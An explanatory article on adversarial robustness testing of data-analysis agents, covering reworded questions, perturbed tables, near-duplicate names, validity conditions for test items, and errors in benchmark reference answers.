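# Adversarial testing of data-analysis agents: reworded questions, misleading tables and near-duplicate names

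## What a data-analysis agent does and why it is tested on altered data

A data-analysis agent is a language model that answers questions about tables by inspecting files and running code or database queries over several steps. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a given text, which can include writing code. In adversarial testing, a tester deliberately makes the questions and tables harder than those in the usual test set and records the agent's answers. The changes can be slight. For example, a question may use a word that is not in the table, a subtotal may sit among the ordinary rows, or two customers may have almost the same name.

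Take a small company's sales table for 2025:

| customer_id | customer | year | sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | Northgate Supply Ltd | 2025 | 40,000 |
| 114 | Northgate Supply Ltd | 2025 | 25,000 |
| 114 | Northgate Supply Ltd | 2025 | 15,000 |
| 205 | Harrow Tools | 2025 | 30,000 |

Someone asks, "What were total 2025 sales to Northgate Supply Ltd?" The answer is 80,000, the sum of the three rows with customer id 114. The unaltered question and table together make up a clean item.

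### From a question to a number

The agent reads the question and works out that it asks for one customer's total sales in one year. Then it finds the file. This is trivial with a single table of four rows, but *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 344 test tasks for such agents, supplies an average of 493 megabytes of data per task, which an agent can only explore piece by piece. Most of what follows concerns the next step, in which the agent matches the words of the question to parts of the table: "sales" to the column of that name, "2025" to a value in the year column, and "Northgate Supply Ltd" to three rows. It writes code that uses these matches, for instance `df.query("customer == 'Northgate Supply Ltd' and year == 2025").sales.sum()` in pandas, the usual Python library for tables. It runs the code, looks at the output, may revise the code, and reports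 a figure.

*SleuthBench* (2026), a test of statistical analysis on edited tables, gives its agents a Python tool and keeps the table out of the prompt, because language models that read a table directly are unreliable even at looking up a cell. Running code also gives the agent feedback. If it misspells a column name, Python stops with an error message and the agent can try again. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026) instructs the model to debug and retry up to five times if execution fails.

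A wrong binding gives no such warning. If the agent searches for "Northgate Supply Limited", no row matches, and pandas returns 0 as the sum of an empty selection. If it doesn't filter by customer, it adds up the whole column and reports 110,000. If it stops at the first matching row, it reports 40,000. All three programs run without errors, and a manager who doesn't know the accounts has no particular reason to doubt 110,000.

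Such failures occur in practice. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) tested models on text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a query in the database language SQL, with the same data stored under several table designs. Models commonly wrote queries that ran successfully but returned only zeros, empty results or nulls, often because they had too little information about the values in the data, even when they had read the table design correctly. *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (2025), which examined 121 queries on a hard text-to-SQL test set, describes errors that are harder to notice than a result of zero. One model took "frequency" to mean how often a text occurred in a file, while the reference answer counted the distinct pairs of repository and programming language associated with the text. Another, working on gene expression, took the logarithm of an average, where the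 field's convention is to average the logarithms. With two readings of 0 and 99, adding 1 before taking logarithms to base 10, the model's order gives about 1.70 and the conventional order gives 1. The same analysis found that early errors carry forward. A misread intention leads to the wrong column later, and the later steps may be correct given the earlier mistake. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *TrustDABench* that current models are better at following an executable path than at checking whether the data support it.

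### What a tester changes, and what can happen

A perturbation is a controlled change to the question or the table of a clean item, and an operator is one repeatable type of such change. To provoke wrong bindings, a tester can reword the question, for example by asking for Northgate's "turnover" when the column is labelled "sales". The tester can also change the table. If a subtotal row of 80,000 is added under the three Northgate rows, an agent may add everything up and report 160,000. A third kind of change adds near-duplicate entities, which are records or names that look almost alike, whether they denote one thing or several. If the tester adds a new customer called Northgate Supplies Ltd, with its own id, the agent may treat two companies as one. It may also leave out sales that belong in the total if a row for customer 114 is added under the spelling "Northgate Supply Limited".

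The agent's response to any of these is a correct answer, an abstention or an error, and the right response depends on how the change affected the evidence. An answer-preserving change, such as the subtotal row, leaves 80,000 correct. An evidence-breaking change leaves the data unable to support any single answer. If the tester blanks out the 25,000, the table no longer shows Northgate's total, and the right response is an abstention, in which the agent declines to give a total or asks for clarification, and says that one amount is missing. By default, pandas skips the blank and returns 55,000. An agent that reports this figure without comment has made a silent error, which is a wrong or unsupported answer given without a warning. An agent that declines to answer on the clean table, where the data do support an answer, is over-abstaining. Tests need unanswerable questions to reveal a lack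 of caution, and answerable ones so that an agent that never answers does not get full marks.

### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Data-analysis agents are tested on altered data because ordinary test sets are too tidy. In their survey *Toward Real-World Table Agents*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that most research uses academic datasets with clean structure and simple meaning, while tables in practical use contain noise, irregular layouts and ambiguous abbreviations. They also point out that language models are highly sensitive to the order of rows and columns in a table supplied as text, although reordering normally does not change the table's meaning. A test set with one conventional layout will not reveal this sensitivity.

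The general name for the problem is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which people developed or tested an agent and the inputs it now meets. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on language processing, defines a shift between two datasets as a difference in the joint probability p(x, y) of an input x and its correct output y. Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), the difference can lie in either factor. If only p(x) changes, the inputs look different but the rule that leads from input to correct output stays the same. This is called covariate shift. For example, "How much did we sell to Northgate Supply Ltd in 2025, all told?" rewords the original question without changing its answer. If p(y | x) changes, the same input calls for a different output, as when one company books a sale on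 the day of the order and another on the day of payment. Rewordings and rearranged tables are forms of covariate shift, so a tester can reuse the correct answer from the clean item.

All this requires comparing two datasets, and the training data for a modern language model are usually unavailable. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume training and test data differ without checking, sometimes because the researchers have no access to the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that true out-of-distribution data are hard to define for massively pre-trained models. It therefore trained a model from scratch on GPT-4-written stories with almost no spelling mistakes, so that typos would be new to the model. Someone testing an agent built on a commercial model cannot control the training data in this way.

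There is also some evidence that models have already seen well-known test questions. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 write ten paraphrases of each question in four text-to-SQL test sets, ranked them by how far their sentence structure departed from the original, and compared six models' accuracy on the originals and paraphrases. On Spider, a very widely used set from 2018, every model lost upwards of 10 to 15 percentage points at the most distant ranks, while accuracy hardly changed on BIRD, from 2023. The paper interprets this pattern as consistent with memorised or nearly memorised questions, because a general weakness with unusual sentences would have hurt all four sets more evenly. That seems reasonable, but the sets differ in much besides age, and the result does not prove that Spider was in any given model's training data. *Investigating the Impact of Data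 Contamination of Large Language Models* (Ranaldi and colleagues, 2024) tested for contamination more directly with Termite, a new collection of databases and questions that no model had seen and that stays unseen only until a developer trains on it. GPT-3.5 did much worse on Termite than on Spider.

So it is better for a tester to call a question "out of distribution" relative to a named reference set than to make the claim absolute. The reference set can be the development set, meaning the questions the builders used to tune the agent, or a log of users' questions. For example, anyone with last quarter's log can check the claim that none of its 2,000 questions contains the word "turnover". The model has almost certainly encountered the word before, but the test doesn't depend on whether it has.

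### Searching for failures and estimating a rate

NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The tester chooses each attempt based on earlier results. If "Northgate Supply Limited" produces a 0, she tries "Northgate", then "the Northgate account", and investigates any wording that fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this freedom to adapt as a key advantage over fixed tests. It also warns that finding nothing does not show that the risks are low, since teams with limited access or resources frequently miss bugs.

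In benchmarking, the tester fixes a set of questions beforehand, runs the agent on all of them and reports the share it gets right. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two things this share might estimate, accuracy on exactly these questions and accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. The second estimate has wider error margins because the questions are only a sample of that population. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls such tests a common measuring instrument, useful where time or expertise is limited, but says they cannot serve every purpose.

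Failures found by searching for them show how an agent can fail, not how often it does. A tester who tries 40 phrasings in search of failures and finds 10 has not measured a failure rate of 25 percent, because a more skilful tester could have found 20. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the value of a clean result depends on how common the failure is. An agent that fails on 1 percent of items would pass 299 independent items in a row slightly less than one time in twenty, so a clean run of that length is decent evidence against a failure rate that high. A clean run of 520 items is almost no evidence against a failure that occurs once in 100,000. Kaur writes about harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to wrong totals.

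The two activities work well in sequence. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites the AI developer Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can prepare for automated, quantitative evaluation. The paper adds that automated red-teaming has made the distinction between them less clear. In the sales example, the tester's search finds the failure on "Limited". The tester then writes an operator that replaces "Ltd" with "Limited" in the question, applies it to every clean item that names a limited company, and counts the failures.

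### From altered test sets to tests of agents

Researchers were testing systems on altered data before data-analysis agents existed. *ROBUT* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a large set of altered table questions, traces the practice to Cho and colleagues, who found in 2018 that rewording a question markedly lowered the accuracy of table question answering, and to Yang and colleagues, who reported a dramatic drop in 2022 after shuffling rows or columns. In text-to-SQL, Gan and colleagues studied synonyms in 2021, and the Dr.Spider test set used language models to write altered questions in 2023. RADAR (2025) tested the analysis of imperfect tables and found that the imperfections substantially degraded it. By 2026 the system under test was often an agent with a code sandbox, as in *TrustDABench* and *SleuthBench*, and researchers had begun to study which step goes wrong. *Understanding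 Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) separates finding a data error from dealing with it. It tested three systems on 154 reviewed cases, with the errors in the tables either marked or already repaired. Accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones, so the systems often failed to reach the right answer even when the errors were pointed out to them.

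## Designing test items and checking that they are valid

Before running an agent on an altered item, the tester has to decide whether the right response is the same answer as before, a new answer, or no answer. If the tester gets this wrong, they will count good behaviour as failure.

The question about Northgate's 2025 total can go any of these ways, depending on the change:

| Change to the sales table | Right response |
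|---|---|
| Add a Northgate row of 80,000, marked as a subtotal | The same answer, 80,000 |
| Replace the 15,000 with 20,000 | A new answer, 85,000 |
| Blank out the 25,000 | No total, because one amount is missing |

Small details in a test item can change which answer is correct. Suppose the tester adds the row of 80,000 but forgets to label it as a subtotal. Nothing in the table distinguishes it from a fourth sale, so the correct total is 160,000. A tester who still expects 80,000 will wrongly fail an agent that reports 160,000.

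Items with a new answer take more work, since the tester has to compute the new total, but only they can reveal that an agent has memorised the answer to a well-known test question. Without looking at the data, such an agent can pass every version that keeps the original answer.

### Conditions for a valid item

In August 2026 Shi and colleagues formalized this decision in TrustDABench, a set of 2,340 altered items on which they tested eight language models. They built the set from two existing collections, AIDABench-QA and DABench, whose questions require looking up or calculating values from spreadsheets and CSV files (tables stored as plain text).

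Their starting point is a quantity A(Q, T), the answerability of a question Q on a table or set of tables T. It equals 1 if the question is completely specified, its words match the data in only one way, and the evidence is sufficient and consistent. Otherwise it equals 0. Every clean item has A(Q, T) = 1 and a correct answer y*. An operator δ turns T into a perturbed table T′ = δ(T), and the item is valid if it meets the condition for its type:

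- For an answer-preserving change, A(Q, T′) = 1 and the correct answer is still y*.
- For an evidence-breaking change, A(Q, T′) = 0 and nothing else in T′ allows anyone to recover the lost evidence.

An agent passes an answer-preserving item if it returns y*. It passes an evidence-breaking item if it abstains (⊥), and the abstention must identify what is missing and give no concrete answer.

These conditions treat analysis as a chain of K steps. At step k, F_k is 1 if the table supplies accurate, sufficient and consistent evidence, and R_k is 1 if the model can move correctly from that evidence to the next step. The correct answer is reachable only if the product of all the F_k and R_k is 1, so a single 0 makes it unreachable. In the sales example, the steps are finding Northgate's rows, reading the amounts and adding them. Blanking the 25,000 sets F to 0 at the reading step. Nobody measures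 these values individually, and the notation is mainly useful for identifying whether a failure comes from the table or the agent. If an answer-preserving item is valid, every F_k is still 1, so any failure must come from the agent.

Testers can easily overlook the requirement that there be no other way to get the answer. Suppose a tester blanks out the 25,000 in a copy of the table that already has the subtotal row. The question looks unanswerable, but an agent can calculate the missing amount as 80,000 − 40,000 − 15,000, or read the total from the subtotal row. Each change is fine alone, but combining them makes the item invalid. Summary sheets, hidden columns and percentages printed beside a total can also let an agent recover the answer.

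Shi and colleagues state their conditions for altered tables and an unaltered question. The same conditions work for a reworded question Q′ if the tester uses A(Q′, T) instead of A(Q, T′). They do not cover items whose correct answer changes, and TrustDABench contains no such items. A tester who wants to include them has to add the condition that A(Q, T′) = 1 and compute the new correct answer independently of the agent.

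### How TrustDABench's items were made

Of the 19 operators in TrustDABench, 12 leave the correct answer unchanged. They reorder, re-encode or reorganise the data, or add material that the question doesn't need. The other seven damage the evidence needed to answer the question. They delete a necessary column, blank out values, withhold a file, remove something needed only late in the calculation, remove structural markers such as sheet names, insert conflicting values for the same fact, or give two different columns the same header.

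To build a test item, a program first summarises the files. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the summary with the question and the reference answer, picks suitable operators from the fixed list, and names the exact column, rows or file to change. A second model, Kimi-K3, opens the files with Python and makes the planned change with the smallest possible edit. If the change is meant to preserve the answer, it must also recompute the answer before and after the edit, and reject the item if it can't show that the two agree.

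Many of the instructions to this second model are meant to prevent side effects. It must edit a copy of an Excel workbook in place rather than write the whole workbook out again, because rewriting can turn the text "01" into the number 1. An agent that looked up "01" would then fail for a reason unrelated to the operator.

For several operators, the model must also work out the wrong answer an agent would give if it fell into the trap, and confirm that it differs from the right one. The subtotal item meets this requirement (160,000 against 80,000). An item would fail it if the tester converted the sales column to thousands, updated the header, and asked what share of all sales went to Northgate. The answer is 72.7 percent in either unit, so an agent that ignores the new header still gets it right. TrustDABench's rules exclude such items.

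Next, a program compared the files before and after the edit to check that the change had happened and was confined to the permitted place. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether the candidates that passed were answerable. Finally, ten experts each reviewed a subset of the remaining candidates. Shi and colleagues kept an item only if at least 90 percent of its votes were in favour, and about 86 percent of the candidates remained.

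The 1,205 evidence-breaking items are spread unevenly across operators, with 396 removing a field and only 18 removing structural context. Shi and colleagues did not force equal numbers, because that would have required invalid or unnatural edits to many source questions. This choice is sensible, but an average over the whole set mostly reflects the common operators, and a result for an operator with 18 items is rough.

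### What model-made and model-checked items may miss

Shi and colleagues describe the model that validates the items as independent, with no access to the plans and records of the earlier stages. Their published prompts match this description only for answer-preserving items, where the validator receives both versions of the files, the operator's rule and the reference answer, but not the constructor's plan or claims. For evidence-breaking items, the prompt includes the selection plan, the constructor's expected answer and a summary of the edit.

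Showing the validator the construction record probably weakens the check. The hard part of validating an evidence-breaking item is finding a route to the answer that the constructor overlooked, and a checker who has just read why there is no route is less likely to look for one. Under the prompt, the validator is also limited to three Python calls and must not fail an item merely because it hasn't exhausted every theoretical path. Human expert review doesn't fully make up for this, because the experts also saw the complete construction record before voting. Their votes show that they found the argument for each item convincing, but not that anyone tried and failed to answer the question from the altered files alone.

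One of the ten illustrative cases in Shi and colleagues' paper is open to dispute. The question begins "for records with transaction data" and asks for the average number of transactions and the average transaction amount over 21 suppliers. The constructor blanked out one supplier's amount but left its transaction count of 26 in place. A Gemini model averaged the 20 remaining amounts and failed the item, because the expected response was to report that the missing amount prevents an exact average. Shi and colleagues reason that the supplier still has a transaction count and so belongs in the average. But an analyst could fairly read the opening words as an instruction to leave out a supplier with no amount, so the question may have an exact answer. Mentioning the blank would be good practice under either reading, but it doesn't require refusing to give an average.

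Using models to make the items also limits their range, because each item requires one model to notice an opportunity, another to act on it and a third to approve the result. Kinds of messy data that current models don't recognise will therefore rarely be included. If the validator misreads a table in the same way as the agent under test, it can approve a wrong expected answer, which then counts against agents that read the table correctly. A GPT model validated the items, and GPT-5.5, one of the eight models tested, was best at refusing. This may well be a coincidence, but a tester can avoid the doubt by validating with a model from a developer whose agents are not in the test.

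A simple way to check an evidence-breaking item is to give the altered files and the question to someone who doesn't know about the edit, and ask for every answer the data could support. If that person finds exactly one defensible answer, the item is not evidence-breaking. For an answer-preserving item, they should find only the original answer.

### Errors in the reference answers

An altered item takes its reference answer from the clean item, so an error in that answer carries over to every altered version. Audits of text-to-SQL test sets suggest that such errors are common. In these sets, the reference is usually a query that a person wrote, and a system passes if its query returns the same result.

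The largest of these audits covers about 2,500 items drawn at random from the training data of BIRD, a text-to-SQL set from 2023, and is reported in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026). SQL experts checked the items in two to four independent rounds and corrected something in 61 percent of them: the reference query in 52 percent, the question in 26 percent, and the background notes in 18 percent. One expert-corrected version of a smaller set, drawn from BIRD's development data, changes 26.5 percent of the reference queries. Another version of the same set, which leaves the questions unchanged, changes 16.1 percent. The rates depend on how strict the auditors are and on whether they fix a mismatch by changing the query or the question. Even the lowest rate is large compared with the differences that people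 usually want to measure.

*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how a faulty reference query can go unnoticed. One BIRD question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain antibody. The database records normal results as "-" or "+-", and the reference query tries to exclude both with the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. But SQL treats `'+-'` as a separate condition that is always false, so the query excludes only "-" and keeps patients with "+-". On BIRD's own database, however, the faulty query and a correct one both return 28 August 1989.

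Klopfenstein and colleagues found the error by using a program that searches for a small database on which two queries give different results, rather than relying on that one database. All ten text-to-SQL systems they examined had written queries that differed from the faulty reference. Over BIRD as a whole, the systems' measured accuracy fell by 11.3 to 14.2 percent under this stricter comparison, and their ranking changed substantially. Klopfenstein and colleagues found that the reference query was often the wrong one, so the whole drop can't be blamed on the systems.

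This matters a lot for altered tables, because an altered table is a new database. Suppose a tester adds a patient born in 1995 whose only result is "+-". The faulty reference query returns her birth date, while an agent that understood the question still returns 1989, so the tester wrongly records a failure. The risk is greatest for items with a new answer, because the obvious way to get that answer is to run the old query on the new data. For answer-preserving changes, TrustDABench counts only items whose clean version the agent got right. This filter removes many bad references but not this one, because the faulty query and a correct one give the same answer on the clean data.

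In other cases the reference is one of several reasonable answers. Another BIRD question asks how many male patients with Behçet disease, tested between 1995 and 1997, did not stay in hospital. A query that counts patients and one that counts examinations both return 2 on the test database, and Klopfenstein and colleagues regard both queries as defensible. Similarly, Fresno is both a city and a county in California, so a query for schools "in Fresno" could filter on either column. Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025) argue in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* that benchmarks with exactly one reference per question ignore this ambiguity. Their example is a question that asks for the first name of the oldest person, which assumes that there is only one. If two people tie, a system might return both names or either of them, and a test with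 a single reference will mark some of these answers wrong.

Grading by results alone can also accept wrong queries, because a wrong query can return the right rows by luck. Zhu and Choi found that this happened at an average rate of 32.8 percent in their experiments. If the agent then returns the wrong rows on a perturbed version, the change appears to have caused the failure, when the agent had misunderstood the question all along.

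### Fixed operators and automated search

With fixed operators, the tester chooses the changes beforehand and applies each one wherever it fits. Alternatively, a program can search for the version of each item that is hardest for the agent. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this while trying to keep the correct answer unchanged.

They tested the method on three existing datasets. The closest to data analysis is FinQA, whose questions require arithmetic on the text and tables of company reports. The models were three sizes of Qwen3.5 with reasoning mode switched off. They answered from a single prompt and had no tools, so they were not agents in the sense used here.

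HARDEN starts from an input x with correct answer y. A language model first lists eight to eleven ways of making inputs of this type harder. For FinQA these include shortening row labels, adding similar rows or subtotals, mixing number formats, and moving a fact into a footnote. In each of four rounds, the model then writes eleven variants. Each variant x′ has to pass three checks. The evidence for y must still be there, the input must look realistic, and the file must still run in the original test. Language models make the first two of these judgements by majority vote of three calls. The score of a surviving variant is

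s(x′) = (1/T) Σ Grade(ŷ_t, y),

the average grade over T = 10 sampled responses ŷ_t. The program keeps the five variants with the lowest scores and uses the best of them as the starting point for the next round. It discards any variant with a score of exactly 0, on the theory that an item nobody ever gets right is probably broken. This is a reasonable precaution, though it also throws away valid items that the model can't do.

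The search lowered the smallest model's accuracy on 200 FinQA cases from 71.6 to 49.4 percent. Kumaran and colleagues also asked a model to write one harder version of each case without feedback from the model under test. After they replaced the versions that failed the checks with the originals, accuracy fell only to 69.8 percent. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, the same method raised the smallest model's accuracy from 76.1 to 80.2 percent. People and models are apparently not very good at guessing what will be difficult.

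It is less certain that the harder items still have the same correct answer. Kumaran and colleagues showed people 40 of the altered cases, half of which the automatic check had rejected for losing the answer. Panels of three reviewers, voting by majority, accepted 39 of the 40, including 19 of the 20 rejects. Either the check is far too strict or the reviewers couldn't see what was wrong. In a second study, on 21 FinQA pairs that Kumaran and colleagues had labelled themselves, the check agreed with the labels 85.7 percent of the time, which is some support for the check, though the sample is very small. These results are also a reason for caution about expert votes in general. A tester who relies on them can include a few deliberately broken items, such as one with an unmarked subtotal, and count how many the reviewers catch.

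Searching for harder versions of test items also changes what an average score means. HARDEN found a harder valid version for 126 of the 200 cases, and accuracy on those fell from 92.2 to 57.0 percent. It left the other 74 unchanged, and these were already difficult, with an original accuracy of about 37 percent, calculated by subtraction. The 49.4 percent average combines both groups, so it is not the model's accuracy on hard financial questions. Like a count of failures found by hand, it depends partly on the skill of the search.

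Picking the variant with the lowest score also makes the case look harder than it is. Suppose all 44 variants of a case passed the checks and the model's true accuracy on every one was 80 percent. With ten responses per variant, the lowest score would be 50 percent or less about three times in four, purely by chance. A tester who searches for the hardest variants should therefore run the chosen ones again and report only the new responses.

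HARDEN picks items because one particular model failed them, and Kumaran and colleagues have not measured whether those items are equally hard for other models. If a tester searches for items that agent X fails and then uses them to compare X with agent Y, the comparison favors Y. Fixed operators avoid this bias if the tester chose them without looking at either agent's failures.

### Ordinary mess and planted data

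The flaws in these tables represent ordinary data problems, such as a cell that a clerk left empty or a subtotal that an export program added. TrustDABench forbids its constructor to put text addressed to the model into a table. The field's vocabulary can wrongly suggest an attacker, because TrustDABench's code calls its operators "attacks" and the share of items that a change spoils is usually called the attack success rate.

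Data planted to manipulate an agent are a separate problem from ordinary flaws in data. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six data-analysis systems against deliberate attacks and found substantial vulnerabilities. A tester should keep such cases in a separate set with a separate score, because a combined score would not describe how an agent handles either problem. The frequency of ordinary flaws can be estimated from past files. If 3 percent of a company's sales tables have blank amounts, for example, that rate helps predict how many will have them next month. Past files are much less useful for predicting attacks, because an attacker chooses where to strike and changes methods when one stops working.

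### Checking two items on the sales table

The right response is 80,000 for the subtotal item and an abstention for the blanked item. Several of the checks below come from Zhu and Choi's list for auditing questions and queries.

1. Two people work out the clean answer separately, from the question and the table alone. Both should get 80,000. If one of them asks whether "sales" includes tax, the question needs rewording before anything else happens.

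2. The tester checks that every condition in the question affects the answer. Here one doesn't. All four rows are from 2025, so an agent that ignores the year still gets 80,000. A Northgate row of 10,000 for 2024 fixes this, since ignoring the year then gives 90,000. The row has to go into the clean version as well.

3. The tester writes down the right response before any agent runs. For the blanked item this includes the reason, that one of Northgate's 2025 amounts is missing.

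4. The subtotal must be recognisable and still tempting. If the tester writes "Subtotal, Northgate" in the customer column, an agent that filters on the exact name skips the row without ever having noticed it. It is better to give the row Northgate's usual id and name and add a column `row_type`, with "sale" in the ordinary rows and "subtotal" in the new one. Careless addition now gives 160,000.

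5. For the blanked item, the tester looks for other routes to the 25,000. The subtotal row must not be in this version. Nor must a grand total of 110,000 for 2025, because subtracting Harrow's 30,000 and the visible 55,000 gives the missing amount.

6. A program compares the files cell by cell. In the blanked item exactly one cell should differ. In the subtotal item, the only differences should be the new row and the new column.

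7. Someone who hasn't seen the edits tries to answer both items. If that person reports a total for the blanked item and can defend it, the item is invalid, whatever the tester intended.

The tester should repair or drop a faulty item before running any agent. Some faults will surface only later, when an agent gives an unexpected answer that turns out to be right. The tester then has to re-examine the items the agent passed as carefully as those it failed. Otherwise the corrections will lower the failure rate simply because nobody looked for mistakes among the passes.

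## Rewording the question

Both items in that checklist alter the table. A tester can also leave the files unchanged and change the question, and the old reference answer still applies if the meaning is the same. "How much did Northgate Supply buy from us in 2025?" still has the answer 80,000. "How is Northgate Supply doing?" has no single answer, because the person might want to know the sales total, the trend, or whether the company pays its bills, and the table has figures only for the sales total.

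### Kinds of rewording

Each of these questions keeps the answer 80,000 on the sales table:

| Change | Reworded question |
|---|---|
| Synonym for a column name | What revenue did Northgate Supply Ltd bring in during 2025? |
| Informal request | hey, what did Northgate Supply Ltd spend with us in 2025? |
| Relative date | What were total sales to Northgate Supply Ltd last year? |
| Negation | What were total 2025 sales, leaving out every customer except Northgate Supply Ltd? |
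| Irrelevant context | I'm seeing Harrow Tools on Thursday, but first, what were total 2025 sales to Northgate Supply Ltd? |

The relative date needs the most care. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, lists "last year" among the phrases that a system has to convert into actual dates. The test item has to state the date of the question. Otherwise the reference answer will be wrong from January 2027, when "last year" will mean 2026 and the table has no rows for that year.

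The irrelevant context in the last row deliberately names the table's other customer, so an agent that filters on the first company in the message returns 30,000. A remark about the weather would be a much weaker test because it wouldn't give the agent a wrong customer to filter on.

It is best to make one change at a time. "How much did Northgate Supply buy from us in 2025?" replaces "sales" with "buy", but it also drops "Ltd" from the company's name, and an agent that filters on the exact name gets 0. If the agent fails, the tester has to run each change separately to find out which one caused the failure.

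Srikanth, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) point out in *SQLSpace* that most earlier test sets rely on changes that experts thought of in advance. They instead had language models describe existing questions and propose shared properties, such as the use of exact column names. A tester can use the resulting 187 properties to look for groups of questions on which a model does badly. The groups are rough, since the model that decides whether a question has a property was right only 73 percent of the time.

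### Checking that the meaning survives

*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how models respond to changed prompts, asked expert annotators to judge, yes or no, whether each change had altered or removed crucial information, making the old answer unreliable. The experts judged 35 items for each combination of test set and type of change, and GPT-5 applied the same rule to 2,400 items. The vast majority passed, and the failures came from only two test sets and two types of change. If bad items cluster like this, it makes sense for a tester to check every item of the affected type by hand.

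Listing what the question requires before rewording it also helps. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, had a language model write sets of requests that should differ in only one phrase. When the model worked from a plan listing the shared requirements, 52 of 60 drafts kept them all, compared with 32 when it wrote the requests directly. For the Northgate question, the list is one customer, one year, and the sum of the sales.

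Automatic similarity scores are a weaker check than the blind one used for altered tables. They compare the general content of two sentences, so a paraphrase that says 2024 instead of 2025 would probably score higher than a faithful one in unusual words. In the blind check, someone who hasn't seen the original question writes the calculation for the reworded one. It should agree with the original calculation on the clean table and on a copy with extra customers and years.

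### Writing paraphrases from the reference query

A tester can also generate new questions without using the original one. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025) gave a language model the reference query and the database's table and column names, and asked for ten logically equivalent questions that differed in wording and structure. The same model then translated each question back into SQL. They used 1,000 questions from Spider's development set.

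| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Accuracy on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% |

Some of these drops probably come from bad paraphrases. One original question asks how many countries each continent has and requests the continent's id, its name and the count. The paraphrase asks, "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" Names and counts are a sensible answer to the paraphrase, but they lack the id that the original requested. Safarzadeh and colleagues consider a paraphrase reliable if its similarity score is above 0.6, and more than 98 percent of the paraphrases meet this threshold, but a paraphrase can easily do so while omitting a requested column.

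Each model answered paraphrases it had written itself. The smallest model's drop of 20.4 points may partly reflect that it writes worse paraphrases, and the experiment can't separate this from how well it understands them. Giving every model the same paraphrases would have removed this difference.

The effect was much smaller on BIRD. Llama 3.3 70B scored 59.5 percent on original single-table questions and 59.7 percent on their paraphrases. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy from 56.5 to 52.1 percent on questions that required joining two tables, but raised it slightly on those that required three. SPENCE, a later study by Safarzadeh and colleagues, found a similar contrast between Spider and BIRD. In both studies, memorised Spider questions could explain part of the difference.

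SQL2NL mostly tests new sentences in familiar vocabulary, because the model writing the paraphrases sees the column names. It therefore reveals little about how an agent handles a word like "turnover" when the column is called something else. It also shows that failures often depend on the particular sentence. GPT-4o-mini got at least one correct answer for 81.3 percent of questions when it tried the original wording ten times, and for 84.6 percent when it tried ten paraphrases once each, even though its average accuracy on a single paraphrase was lower than on the original.

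### Results on newer models

The models in the table date from 2024, and at least one test of 2026 models found no such drop. *AI4Fire* (2026) asked 156 questions about a database of 2.3 million wildfire records. With a tool for running SQL, four proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored between 99.4 and 100 percent, and neither of two rewordings changed any model's score on any question. But because the models answered nearly every question correctly, the test can't show much about how rewording affects harder questions. All 156 questions also came from twelve templates, and *AI4Fire* cautions that a perfect score may reflect familiarity with the templates.

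Rewording a question still changes the queries that some recent models write. *SQLStructEval* (2026) paraphrased 200 Spider questions and found that, for 180 of them, at least one paraphrase changed the query structure GPT-5-mini produced most often. GPT-5-mini produced an average of about 13 different structures per question, compared with 1.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. Queries with different structures can return the same rows, so a change in structure is not necessarily an error.

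Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that wording still matters. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna 100 BIRD questions as written, and then an exact description of what each reference query does. The models answered 49 to 74 percent of the original questions correctly, and 96 to 100 percent from the descriptions. So the models can write the SQL but often can't tell from the question what BIRD expects. The descriptions also specify output columns and other details that no reader could infer, so the gap is an upper limit on how much the wording lowers accuracy.

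### Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar tasks

An agent can fail a reworded question because it misreads a familiar request or because it can't do the calculation. Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) tested these two causes separately in *GLARE*. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, to write SQL for questions about which objects influence an image classifier. All 50,000 training examples came from 24 query templates, so they knew which wordings and query types were absent from this training.

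| Test questions | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same templates, same kinds of wording | 500 | 95.2% |
| Same templates, database with other object names | 500 | 89.6% |
| Known query types in unfamiliar wording | 182 | 45.1% |
| New query constructs | 118 | 19.5% |

The last two groups make up a 300-item out-of-distribution test, on which 99.3 percent of the model's queries ran but only 35 percent gave the right result. When a question called for an unfamiliar construct, the model usually wrote the closest query it had learned. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, but a user who reads only the answer would not see that it is wrong.

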